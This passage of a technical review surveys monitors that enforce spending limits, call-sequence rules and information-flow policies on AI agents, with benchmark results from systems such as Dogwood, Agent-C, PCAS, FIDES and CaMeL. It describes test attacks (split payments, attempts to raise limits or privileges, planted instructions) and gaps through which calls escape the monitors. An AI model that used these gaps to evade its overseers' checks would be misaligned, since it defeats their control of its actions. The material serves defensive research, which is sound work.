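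According to the documentation, a rule can look back at most 24 hours, so it can't express a monthly cap. When an operator adds or changes one of these rules, AWS also ends the open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history. If a firm tightens its spending limit at noon, the new count therefore omits the morning's spending. The count also includes the request under review, so a rule that requires a count below five allows four calls instead of five.

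Ordinary web services face the same question of what to count by. Kong's *Rate limiting window types* lists network addresses, consumers and credentials as possible keys. Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared* recommends a stable identifier. Cloudflare's limiter counts by network address, which suits a website under attack but fits agents badly, because many agents in one data centre may share an address. Each key that an agent monitor might use has its own gap and its own cost:

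| Counter keyed to | How the total can exceed the limit | Harmless work it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The caller opens another session | One long task with many calls |
| Agent | The owner runs more agents | A busy agent that serves many people |
| Owner | The owner opens a second account | One agent's work, after the owner's other agents have used up the allowance |
| Payee | The money goes to several payees | Ordinary payments by many employees to one large supplier |

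For the daily total, counting by owner is the best of these options, provided the monitor takes the owner's identity from a verified login. If the agent's own program fills in the name, the limit is no stronger than one based on a session ID. Brewer and Nash's warning about separate histories for separate processes applies here almost unchanged. A firm can also run several counters and allow a payment only if it stays within every limit, for example $2,000 a day per owner and $5,000 a week per payee. Each extra counter blocks some workarounds but also stops more legitimate payments. Splitting can also happen without a thief, because agents sometimes split transfers unprompted.

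### A test with split payments

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a check on each call alone with a check on the running total, using 90 cases in a simulated payment system with a daily limit of 500 yuan. In 30 cases, the prompt pushed the agent to move 600 yuan and suggested splitting the sum. In another 30, the agent had to make a single payment of 600 yuan and could try to raise the limit or its own privileges. The remaining 30 were harmless payments within the limits.

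Wu and colleagues tried three guards. A static check judged each call without any history. A language model acted as a judge of the calls. The third guard kept a running total and passed each proposed call to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Of the six models that played the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no valid runs. The paper labels its main result "accuracy", but its other scores match the share of the 60 attacks that each guard blocked:

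| Model playing the agent | Static check | Model as judge | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

In one recorded run, the agent pays 350 yuan and then proposes a payment of 250. The static check would allow the second payment because 250 is below 500, but the guard denies it because the running total would rise to 600.

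We would expect the static check to score 50% if it blocked every attempt to change the rules and no split payments. But Wu and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of attack, and they mention that some tampering also got past the static check. The 98.3% with Gemini Flash is odd for a check that doesn't add up payments. Perhaps that model seldom split the payment and mostly proposed the full 600, which a static check can block. If so, the figures in this column partly depend on what each model tried.

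The running total blocked none of the harmless payments, but this is weak evidence that it avoids over-blocking, because those payments were all within the limits by design and a counter that adds correctly couldn't have blocked them. The test included no legitimate payment over the limit, such as a genuine invoice for 700 yuan. Wu and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of the mechanism, which is a fair description. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, against about 15 seconds for the judge. A plain counter could do the same addition if split payments were the only concern.

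The paper also contains a proof. Let *o* be the total paid so far, ℓ the limit and *p* the agent's privilege level, starting at 0, 500 and 1. The guard allows a call only if the resulting state satisfies two conditions:

- *o* ≤ ℓ
- ℓ ≠ 500 ⟹ *p* ≥ 10

Both conditions hold at the start. After that, the guard either denies a call, which leaves the state unchanged, or allows one that preserves both conditions. By induction, they hold after any number of calls, so an agent with low privileges can never pay out more than 500 yuan in total, however it splits the payments.

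The proof assumes that every payment passes through the guard, that the agent can't alter the rules or the stored total, and that each call does exactly what its parameters state. It also assumes that amounts are never negative, because a negative transfer would lower the total and make room for more spending. The model has no clock, so the total never resets, even though the limit is called daily, and the midnight problem doesn't arise. The model also has only one total, so the proof doesn't cover an owner with five sessions. Wu and colleagues say that the verifier rules out violations of the written rules, but not all unsafe behaviour.

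### Budgets for sub-agents

An agent can hand parts of a task to other agents, known as sub-agents. If each sub-agent receives its own copy of the parent's limit, delegation multiplies the total allowed. For example, if a parent limited to 100 calls starts three sub-agents with the same limit, the four agents can make 400 calls in total.

*Concordat*, a Python library for building agents (Sikaroudi, 2026), avoids this by subtracting each child's allowance from the parent's. If a parent with 100 calls gives 30 to each of three children, it keeps 10, so the total is still 100. The children can delegate further without changing that total. If the parent has a limit on something, each child must have one too, since the parent could otherwise escape its own limit by delegating. The budget can cover tool calls, dollars and the tokens of text a model processes.

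An early version of the library accepted negative amounts when subtracting a child's budget from its parent's, so a parent with 100 calls could give a child −50 and end up with 150. It also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi reports both faults and fixed them in the next version. The library still has no data on model prices, so the application has to report each dollar spent, and if it doesn't, the dollar budget never runs down. Sikaroudi's experiments test the library's confirmation rules and not its budgets, so the case for the subtraction depends on the arithmetic alone.

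Dividing a budget can also block harmless work. A child agent that needs 5 of its 30 calls leaves 25 unused, while another may run out halfway through its task. A shared budget avoids this, but several agents then update the same counter at once.

### Limits that fail by accident

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. The incidents come from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days. Khan searched for projects with budget failures, so the catalogue shows that such failures recur but not how common they are.

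Another 47 entries record missing budget controls, requests for them, or borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism. In the largest group, with 27 entries, agents kept retrying something. In 12 entries the software had no proper budget control, and in 11 the trouble came from passing work to several sub-agents. These counts are rough, because two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately (a Cohen's κ of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

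Khan also reproduced a retry loop from the catalogue to see which limits would contain it. Three popular agent frameworks cap the number of steps or turns. Those caps don't limit spending, because the cost of a step varies, and with one provider's model the spending reached 1,395% of a cap of about half a cent. Two other tools tracked dollars but checked the total only after each call had returned, so they let through one call too many. An extra call to a language model usually costs very little, but if the call is a bank transfer, a check made afterwards is too late to stop it.

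The remedy is to reserve the likely cost before each call and refuse the call if the reservation would exceed the budget. Even then, a shared counter can fail when sub-agents run at the same time. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of 60 units, with each unit worth a thousandth of a cent, for calls that cost 23 units each. Each sub-agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. In all 30 trials, all three checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so they all made their calls and spent 69 units in total. The overrun never happened in 30 trials with a lock that made the check and the reservation a single step, nor did it happen when Khan divided the budget among the sub-agents beforehand. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the overrun can happen but not how often it happens in practice.

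The safe versions also rejected work that the budget could have covered. The locked counter reserved 31 units per call, so it admitted only one sub-agent, although two calls would have cost 46. The divided budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could start. With 100 units to divide, all three finished and spent 69. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the real cost. Better estimates reduce this waste. However, providers bill for the hidden reasoning of some models, which the usual cap on output length doesn't cover, so even a generous reservation may be too small. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's settings for limiting reasoning.

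Payments are easier in this respect, because the amount is known in advance. But the office firm's daily total still has the timing problem if two agents each propose a $1,000 transfer when only $1,000 is left. The monitor has to deduct the amount from the remaining total when it allows the first transfer, and add it back only if that transfer fails.

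## How current systems write and enforce sequence rules

The office firm's two rules are so far written only in English. Before a monitor can enforce them, the firm has to translate them into a language that a program can evaluate. Its choice of language determines which facts about a trace the rules can refer to.

### Languages for single calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call separately. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) class it as privilege control for individual calls, with conditions more complex than a list of allowed and forbidden tools. A policy language limited to individual calls can express the firm's transfer rule but not its email rule, because an email to the supplier looks the same whether or not the agent has read a customer record. The firm could ban all external email, but that would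 also block emails from an agent that had not read any customer records.

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. For the transfer rule, the trigger would be a proposed transfer, the condition an amount above $1,000, and the response a refusal. Palumbo and colleagues list AgentSpec among the systems that can constrain a trace as well as individual calls. But according to Kamath and colleagues, its rules can't refer to facts stored inside the tools. For example, a shop may allow refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but if the agent never looked up how the customer paid, that fact may be missing from the trace. Palumbo and colleagues also say that neither Progent nor AgentSpec can determine which earlier events led to a call, or follow a task from one agent to another. Both assessments come from the developers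 of competing systems.

### Dogwood

Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, extends the Cedar language with conditions that can search the session's earlier events. A rule in either language starts with `permit` or `forbid` and names a caller, an action and a resource. As InfoQ explains, the interpreter runs the search first and gives Cedar the result as one more fact about the request.

Dogwood keeps two principles from Cedar. A `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, and the monitor denies any call that no `permit` rule covers. The office agent therefore couldn't use the new translation service until someone wrote a `permit` rule for it.

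For each call, the monitor can store up to three kinds of event:

- a *request*, once it has authorised the call
- a *response*, once the tool has returned successfully, along with the tool's output
- an *error*, if the monitor denies the call or the tool fails

Rules refer to these events through a few operators. `formerly within 1h` is true if a matching event occurred in the last hour. `since within` is true if a condition has held ever since some starting event, for example if the agent has made no payment since the last approval. `count` gives the number of matching events, and `sum` adds up one of their fields, such as the amount paid.

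With invented tool names and a shortened gateway name, the office agent's email rule looks like this:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Office___send_external_email",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"office-gateway"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Office___read_customer_records"::request{
        eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

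The pattern comes from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, which uses a pair of such rules to make two actions mutually exclusive. The firm needs only one of the pair, because it doesn't mind an email that comes before a read. It also has to write a plain permit for each tool the agent may use. The monitor then reaches these verdicts:

| Sequence of calls | Verdict on the last call |
|---|---|
| Email, then read | Allowed |
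| Read, then email an hour later | Denied |
| Read (denied by the monitor), then email | Allowed |
| Read, then email 25 hours later | Allowed |
| Read in one session, then email in the next | Allowed |
| Read, write to folder, publish folder | Allowed |

An email after a denied read is harmless because the agent received no data. But the 25-hour case is a gap, because a rule can't check actions more than 24 hours old. The ban therefore expires 24 hours after the read, even if the session is still open. Starting a new session ends the ban sooner. The permitted route through the published folder also stays open, because the formal rule doesn't mention publishing either.

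A rule that requires an earlier step should normally refer to the response from that step rather than the request. One of AWS's examples lets an agent transfer money only to an account that it looked up in the past hour. The rule compares the account number in the lookup's output with the one in the proposed transfer. If the monitor denied the lookup, the history contains an error and no response, so the lookup doesn't count. A rule that referred to requests would also accept a lookup that the monitor authorised but that then failed. For approvals, even a response isn't enough, because an approval tool can run successfully and return a refusal. AWS's example about selling shares therefore requires the output to be an approval, and the stock and number of shares to match the proposed sale.

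Rules that set bans or limit running totals should refer to requests rather than responses. InfoQ retells AWS's example of a $5,000 limit on transfers, in which an agent proposes three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has gone through yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. Khan's three sub-agents overran their joint budget in the same way.

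AWS's rule for single-use approvals seems to have this weakness too. It allows a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the last approval. The rule has to check for responses rather than requests, because the proposed transfer already counts as a request and would block itself. But if an agent proposes two transfers together, neither has completed when the monitor checks the other, so one approval could presumably cover both. AWS does warn that `count` can't distinguish between callers, so a rule that requires two approvals would accept two from the same manager. InfoQ lists an operator in the open-source language that counts distinct values, but AWS's guide to the hosted service describes only `count`.

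The hosted service allows 25 temporal rules per policy engine (the component that evaluates the rules) and three temporal operators per rule. This is enough for the office agent. But a firm with five tools that read confidential data and six that can send data out would need 30 rules to forbid each pair separately, five more than the limit.

Temporal conditions also make a rule set harder to analyse. Cedar's tools can prove facts about a rule set before anyone uses it, but they don't support temporal conditions, which is why AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Evaluation can also take longer as the log of events grows. The log needs authentic events and reliable timestamps, and it must keep different customers' histories separate. AWS intends the open-source interpreter for experiments, not production, so anyone who builds a monitor on it has to ensure these log properties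 themselves.

A firm can first run its rules in a log-only mode, in which the monitor records what it would have decided without blocking anything. For the office firm, this would show how many replies to customers the email rule would stop. AWS's guide gives no such measurements, but the developers of two research systems have measured how agents perform under sequence rules.

### Checking a call as the model generates it

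Kamath and colleagues published Agent-C in December 2025. Most monitors wait for the model to finish its request, but Agent-C is built into the process that generates it. Its language has a `Before` predicate for required earlier calls and an `After` predicate for required later ones. `Seq` describes one call followed by another, so the office agent's email rule is a negated sequence:

¬Seq(read_records, True, external_email, True)

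The two "True" conditions mean that the rule applies whatever the arguments of the calls are.

Rules can also query the current state of a tool. In the shop tasks, for example, the agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The order number alone doesn't show who the owner is, so Agent-C looks this up before it decides. The whole check has four steps:

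1. The model generates the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up any state that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. A solver then tests whether both can be true together.
4. If they can, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

The solver tests whether ⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable, where τ is the trace including the new call and Ψ is the set of rules. The formula is satisfiable if at least one continuation of the trace obeys the rules. An `After` rule doesn't block the call that triggers it, because the agent could still make the required call later. If the agent stops without making that call, Agent-C can only end the session with an error, which is the limit Schneider found for halting monitors.

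Agent-C runs a tool only if the solver finds within two minutes that the formulas are satisfiable. Blocking calls that time out is the safe choice, although it could stop harmless calls when the rules are complicated.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can rewind the model's output to the start of the rejected call. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this needs, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt for a new call. When both methods were tested on the open model Qwen3-8B, the agent followed every rule either way, but it completed 42.1% of the shop tasks with rewinding and 36.5% without it.

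Repeated attempts help an honest agent, which may ask for the customer's email address after failing to open the order directly. But the model also keeps producing alternatives until one passes or the attempts run out. If the rules allow a workaround, one of those alternatives may be a step in it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it and also followed the policy:

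| Model and tasks | Followed policy, without Agent-C | Followed policy, with Agent-C | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
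| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

(The overall compliance figures for Claude and GPT-5 mentioned earlier match an average over these tasks and 34 hostile ones.)

The weakest model gained the most. Part of the increase arises because runs that finished the task by breaking the policy counted as failures. The results still show that agents can usually recover from a rejected call. The extra checks raised the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

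AgentSpec enforced the same policies less well than Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, 84.1% of the shop runs and 79.3% of the airline runs followed the policy. AgentSpec failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights, for example. But the agent completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the comparison also depends on how well they used a rival system's language.

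Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 hostile tasks for each domain, each requesting something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another customer's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the hostile user wanted in 29.4% of the shop runs and 11.8% of the airline runs. GPT-5 did so in 3.9% and 2.0%. With Agent-C, all four rates fell to zero. However, the paper counts a run as harmful only if the agent completes the harmful task *and* breaks the policy. A monitor that enforces the policy perfectly must therefore score zero, even if the agent completes a harmful task by a route the policy permits. The hostile tasks were also fixed in advance, and the paper describes no attacker who studied the rules and looked for ways around them.

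### A graph of causes

Palumbo and colleagues introduced the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems (PCAS) in February 2026 and now call it FORGE. It replaces the list of calls with a graph of events, such as messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow connects two events if the later one may depend on the earlier one. When an agent proposes a call, the monitor follows the arrows backwards and applies the rules to everything that may have influenced the call.

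Operators write the rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. The office agent's email rule takes three lines:

```
Secret(e) :- ReadsCustomerRecords(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)   :- ExternalEmail(a), Secret(a).
```

Every read of the customer records counts as secret, and so does any event that depends on a secret one, however many steps later. The monitor denies any external email that counts as secret.

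A graph and a list can disagree when several agents work at once. Suppose agent A reads customer records while agent B writes to suppliers. The monitor could keep one list for both agents, a separate list for each, or a graph:

| Case | One joint list | Separate lists | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads records. B has received nothing from A and emails a supplier. | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |
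| A reads records and sends B a summary. B emails a supplier. | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The joint list blocks B's harmless email because A's read happened first. The separate lists miss the risky email because B never read the records itself. The graph gets both cases right because it has an arrow from A's summary to B's email only if B received the summary.

This advantage mostly disappears when one agent does everything in a single conversation. PCAS treats each message from a model as dependent on the whole history the model received. Once the agent has read a customer record, every later email depends on that read, so the monitor blocks the email about printer paper just as a list would. PCAS also has no operators for time, so a rate limit requires rules that track timestamps.

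Palumbo and colleagues tested PCAS on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench, with four attempts per task. The agents had the written policy in their prompts whether or not the monitor was running. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Airline, without PCAS | Airline, with PCAS | Shop, without PCAS | Shop, with PCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
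| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |

The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 task-model combinations (out of 150) in which the monitor denied at least one call, where success rose by 31.1 percentage points. PCAS gives the agent a reason for each denial, so the agent can correct its mistake before it spoils the task. But Gemini didn't benefit, and its chance of succeeding in all four attempts at an airline task fell from 76% to 68%.

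Palumbo and colleagues compare task success in this test, not the share of runs that followed the policy. *Before the Tool Call* (March 2026) reports that, with the early version of PCAS, compliance rose from 48% to 93% across frontier models, with no violations in the monitored runs. These results are hard to reconcile unless the 93% also reflects something besides violations, such as unfinished tasks.

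Another test, on MALADE, gives clearer figures on compliance. MALADE is a group of five agents that look for evidence of links between drugs and health outcomes. An agent needs approval before it queries a government database of drug labels. Without PCAS, agents based on GPT-4.1 made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, with at least one in every trial. With PCAS, none went through. The agents gave the right answer in all 15 trials either way. The monitor again checks causes, so an approval for one instance of an agent doesn't cover the next instance, even if the approval appears earlier in a shared list. The monitor blocked 40 queries for this reason, and the agents then requested approval and tried again. The average trial took 67 seconds with PCAS and 59 without.

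Palumbo and colleagues also ran two tests with planted instructions. In one, GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing an instruction to send secret plans to an outside address. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With PCAS it sent them in none, and it completed a harmless version of the task every time. With only five trials of a single attack, the test mainly shows that the mechanism works.

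The other test used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds. The agent already had one defence, which repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. With that defence alone, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs. Palumbo and colleagues then added PCAS rules that check whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from. Attack success fell to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell sharply, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The result was very different for the customer-service tasks, where the rules came from a written policy for exactly those tasks.

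Neither of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to PCAS. The AgentDojo attack is a standard one from the benchmark, written without PCAS's rules in mind. In a comparison with other systems, Palumbo and colleagues credit PCAS with guarantees that hostile inputs cannot bypass, but these guarantees don't cover routes that the rules permit.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

Schneider's condition that a monitor must receive every relevant step also applies to Dogwood, Agent-C and PCAS. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on this condition and on the monitor receiving accurate facts about events and their causes. For example, if agent A saves a summary in a shared folder and agent B reads it, the graph must have an arrow between the two events, or B's email will look harmless.

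In PCAS, the monitor intercepts tool calls and requests made through common web libraries, so code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. A milder bypass occurred in the AgentDojo test, where the attack success rate dropped to 0.2% when Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attacks whose calls PCAS had blocked. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final text reply, which the monitor didn't check.

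Agent-C's lookups rely on the similar assumption that no other process changes a tool's state. If an employee transfers an order to another customer between the lookup and the call, Agent-C bases its decision on the old owner.

In AWS's service, the monitor sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS says the monitor covers all tool traffic that goes through this gateway, so an agent with its own password for the mail server could bypass the gateway and send email unchecked. AWS has since announced Strands Box, a sandbox based on Dogwood, for agents that run shell commands and generated code.

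Even calls through the gateway can escape a sequence rule. AWS documents three such problems:

- **Other accounts and regions.** Temporal rules don't control requests from a gateway to a runtime (a hosted environment for agents and tools) in a different AWS account or region.
- **A lost identity token.** AWS connects the steps of a task through a token that travels with each request. Its own components pass the token on automatically. If a request goes through another company's gateway or the firm's own servers, the firm has to add code that forwards the token, and without it the temporal rules don't apply.
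- **A missing permission.** The gateway needs permission to obtain the token. Without it, enforcement fails, and AWS doesn't specify whether the calls then stop or go through.

By contrast, a request without a session ID fails with an error, so forgetting the ID doesn't let a call escape the rules.

Suppose the office firm's gateway is in Frankfurt and its email tool runs in Ireland. Even if the firm writes the email rule correctly, the agent can still read the customer records and email them to anyone, because the rule doesn't control requests between the two regions.

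## Following the data instead of the order of calls

Even when every call reaches the monitor, the office firm's email rule treats everything the agent emails after a read as secret and misses the leak through the published folder. Both faults arise because the rule tracks whether a read has happened, not where the data went.

Information-flow control tracks data by labeling each piece with who may read it and whether it came from a trustworthy source. Anything made from the data inherits the label, and the monitor checks the label before data leaves the system. Dorothy Denning published the basic model in 1976.

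### How labels combine

In May 2025, Microsoft researchers applied this model to agents in a system called FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. If the agent combines *x* and *y* into *z*, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

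A trust label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a mixture counts as trusted only if everything in it is trusted.

Suppose Alice and the office firm's staff may read Alice's record, and Bob and the staff may read Bob's. A summary of both records may then go only to the staff. Before data *d* go to a set of recipients *R*, the monitor checks that *R* ⊆ readers(*d*). For a folder published on the web, *R* is everyone.

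The table compares this check with the email rule. In every case the agent has already read customer records.

| What the agent does next | Email rule | Label check |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a customer's record to a supplier | Denied | Denied |
| Emails a supplier about printer paper | Denied | Allowed |
| Emails Alice the delivery date from her own record | Denied | Allowed |
| Emails Alice a summary of all the records | Denied | Denied |
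| Copies the records to the shared folder and publishes it | Allowed | Denied, if the folder keeps the label |
| Writes only the lunch menu to the folder and publishes it | Allowed | Allowed |

The label check is correct in all six cases. The three-state rule that closed the folder route earlier would also have blocked the lunch menu.

The outcome in the folder case depends on whether the firm's file storage keeps labels. In FIDES's model, whatever a tool writes gets the combined label of the call and the data used, and a later read returns that label. Ordinary shared drives don't usually store these labels, so the firm would have to add them. Without them, the copied records look like any other file when the agent publishes the folder.

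The table also assumes that the monitor can trace which data went into each email. This is possible if a program copied a date from a record into a message. But if a language model wrote the message after reading the records, the safe assumption, which PCAS makes, is that everything in the conversation may have influenced it. The message then carries the combined label of the whole conversation, so even the email about printer paper counts as secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, because eventually every piece of data carries every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

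### How FIDES hides data from the planner

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restricted data out of the planner's view. The planner is the language model that chooses the tool calls. Each call goes through five steps:

1. The planner proposes a call. Its arguments can include the names of variables that hold hidden data.
2. FIDES replaces each name with the stored contents and their label, then checks the call against the policies.
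3. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result, and any stored data it changes, receive the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.
4. FIDES compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the conversation so far.
5. If showing a field would add a restriction to the conversation, FIDES puts the field in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

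If the office agent's records go into a variable, the conversation contains no customer data and the planner can write to the supplier about printer paper. The planner can also send Alice her delivery date without reading it, by passing on the variable that contains it.

When a task requires a model to read the hidden text, FIDES gives the planner access to a second model that has no tools. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants three emails summarized and the summary sent to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails, asks the second model for a summary, and sends the variable that holds the answer. Planted text in an email could make the summary empty or false, but it can't change the recipient or add another call, because the planner never reads that text.

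In other tasks the planner can't choose its next call without some information from the hidden text. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry only if one of the emails proposes a meeting. The planner can query the second model for a yes or no and then read the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the second model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. A yes or no is unlikely to contain an instruction that hijacks the planner. FIDES labels each answer with its type, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but reject free text.

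The planner can also reveal a whole variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, which may block later calls.

### Two policies and the person they trust

FIDES combines two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The planner must have chosen the call in a trusted conversation, and any arguments that matter must be trusted too.
- **Permitted flow.** Every recipient must be allowed to read the data being sent.

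A firm can enforce one of them, accept a call that satisfies either, or require both. The choice makes a large difference to the office agent:

| Proposed call | Trusted action only | Permitted flow only | Either is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading planted text, the planner emails customer records to an outsider | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| After reading planted text, the planner emails a supplier a false order that contains no secret data | Denied | Allowed | Allowed | Denied |
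| At the user's request, the planner emails customer records to an outsider | Allowed | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later Microsoft paper, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept either policy for tools that send data out. They justify this with a threat model in which the user is trusted. If the user asks for secret data to be sent and no untrusted text has influenced the planner, the system treats the disclosure as intentional.

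That is reasonable when the manager sends figures to the firm's auditor, but the employee leaving for a competitor can have the customer list emailed to her in the same way. To stop her, the firm has to block any flow that isn't permitted, whoever asks for it. This also blocks the manager's email unless the label on the figures lists the auditor as a permitted reader.

### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

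Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model now long out of date. They used a standard attack in which the planted text names the tools the agent should call. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary planner and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off. They report no successes with the checks on.

That zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected all three and discounted them. Across all their tests, they discounted cases for three reasons: the monitor had in fact blocked the call, the planted text had only changed some wording, or the policy allowed the action, as with Slack messages that contained no links and disclosed nothing secret. The result therefore shows that no attack broke the policies, though an attacker may still have achieved their goal without breaking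 them.

People can disagree about whether such a case is a failure. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes one involving another system that tracks data. A user asked the agent to book a particular hotel, whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo scored this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the reply. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, as most users would probably want.

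The policy checks cost FIDES a good deal of harmless work. The table gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack present:

| Tasks | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

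The simple average of the completion rates for the four groups is 84% without checks, 42% for the ordinary planner with checks, and 50% for FIDES. Hiding data therefore recovered part of the loss, except on the travel tasks. Those tasks mostly use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted conversation, so the checks seldom blocked the ordinary planner. GPT-4o also often mishandled FIDES's variables on them. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary planner with checks rose from 8 points to 16.

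A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because the policies rule some of them out. In many of the banking tasks, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner has read an untrusted file, FIDES blocks the payment or change of address requested in the file. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended.

The experiment also did not test two parts of the design. FIDES hid untrusted data but did not hide trusted data that were secret. The office agent would need this protection, since the firm's customer records may be both trusted and secret. Costa and colleagues left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed it.

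### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which separates planning from data more strictly. A planning model writes a complete program for the user's request before the system reads any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program. According to Zhou and Zhang, it tracks which other values each value depends on and checks the policies at every tool call. As in FIDES, a second model, which has no tools, reads any text that needs interpretation.

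Suppose the manager asks the office agent to tell the customer with order 114 when it will arrive. With invented tool names, the plan might look like this:

```
record = read_customer_record(order=114)
date   = ask_second_model("expected delivery date", record)
send_external_email(to=record.email, body=date)
```

The interpreter traces both the address and the date to this customer's record. A policy can therefore allow the email, since she may read her own data. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the record, the second model might return a false date. But the program contains no step that sends the customer list to anyone, and the attacker can't add one, because the planning model finished the program before the system read the record.

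An order to a supplier for printer paper also passes, even if the program reads customer records, as long as no part of the order comes from those records. The interpreter can determine this from the program, whereas a monitor can't look inside a language model to see which sentence influenced its answer.

Other research groups have re-run CaMeL to compare it with their own systems. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, used AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with newer models. Their system, ELBA, lets the agent read data and then write more code, and an established information-flow library restricts what that code may do. The table gives the number of tasks each system completed without an attack:

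| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Policies cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed by more than 60% with every model. ELBA's drop was smaller, but it still failed over half the tasks. The two systems enforce different policies and the comparison covers only 21 tasks, so the gap between them is less certain than the drop caused by the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a similar drop on the banking tasks, where CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policies on and about twice as many with them off.

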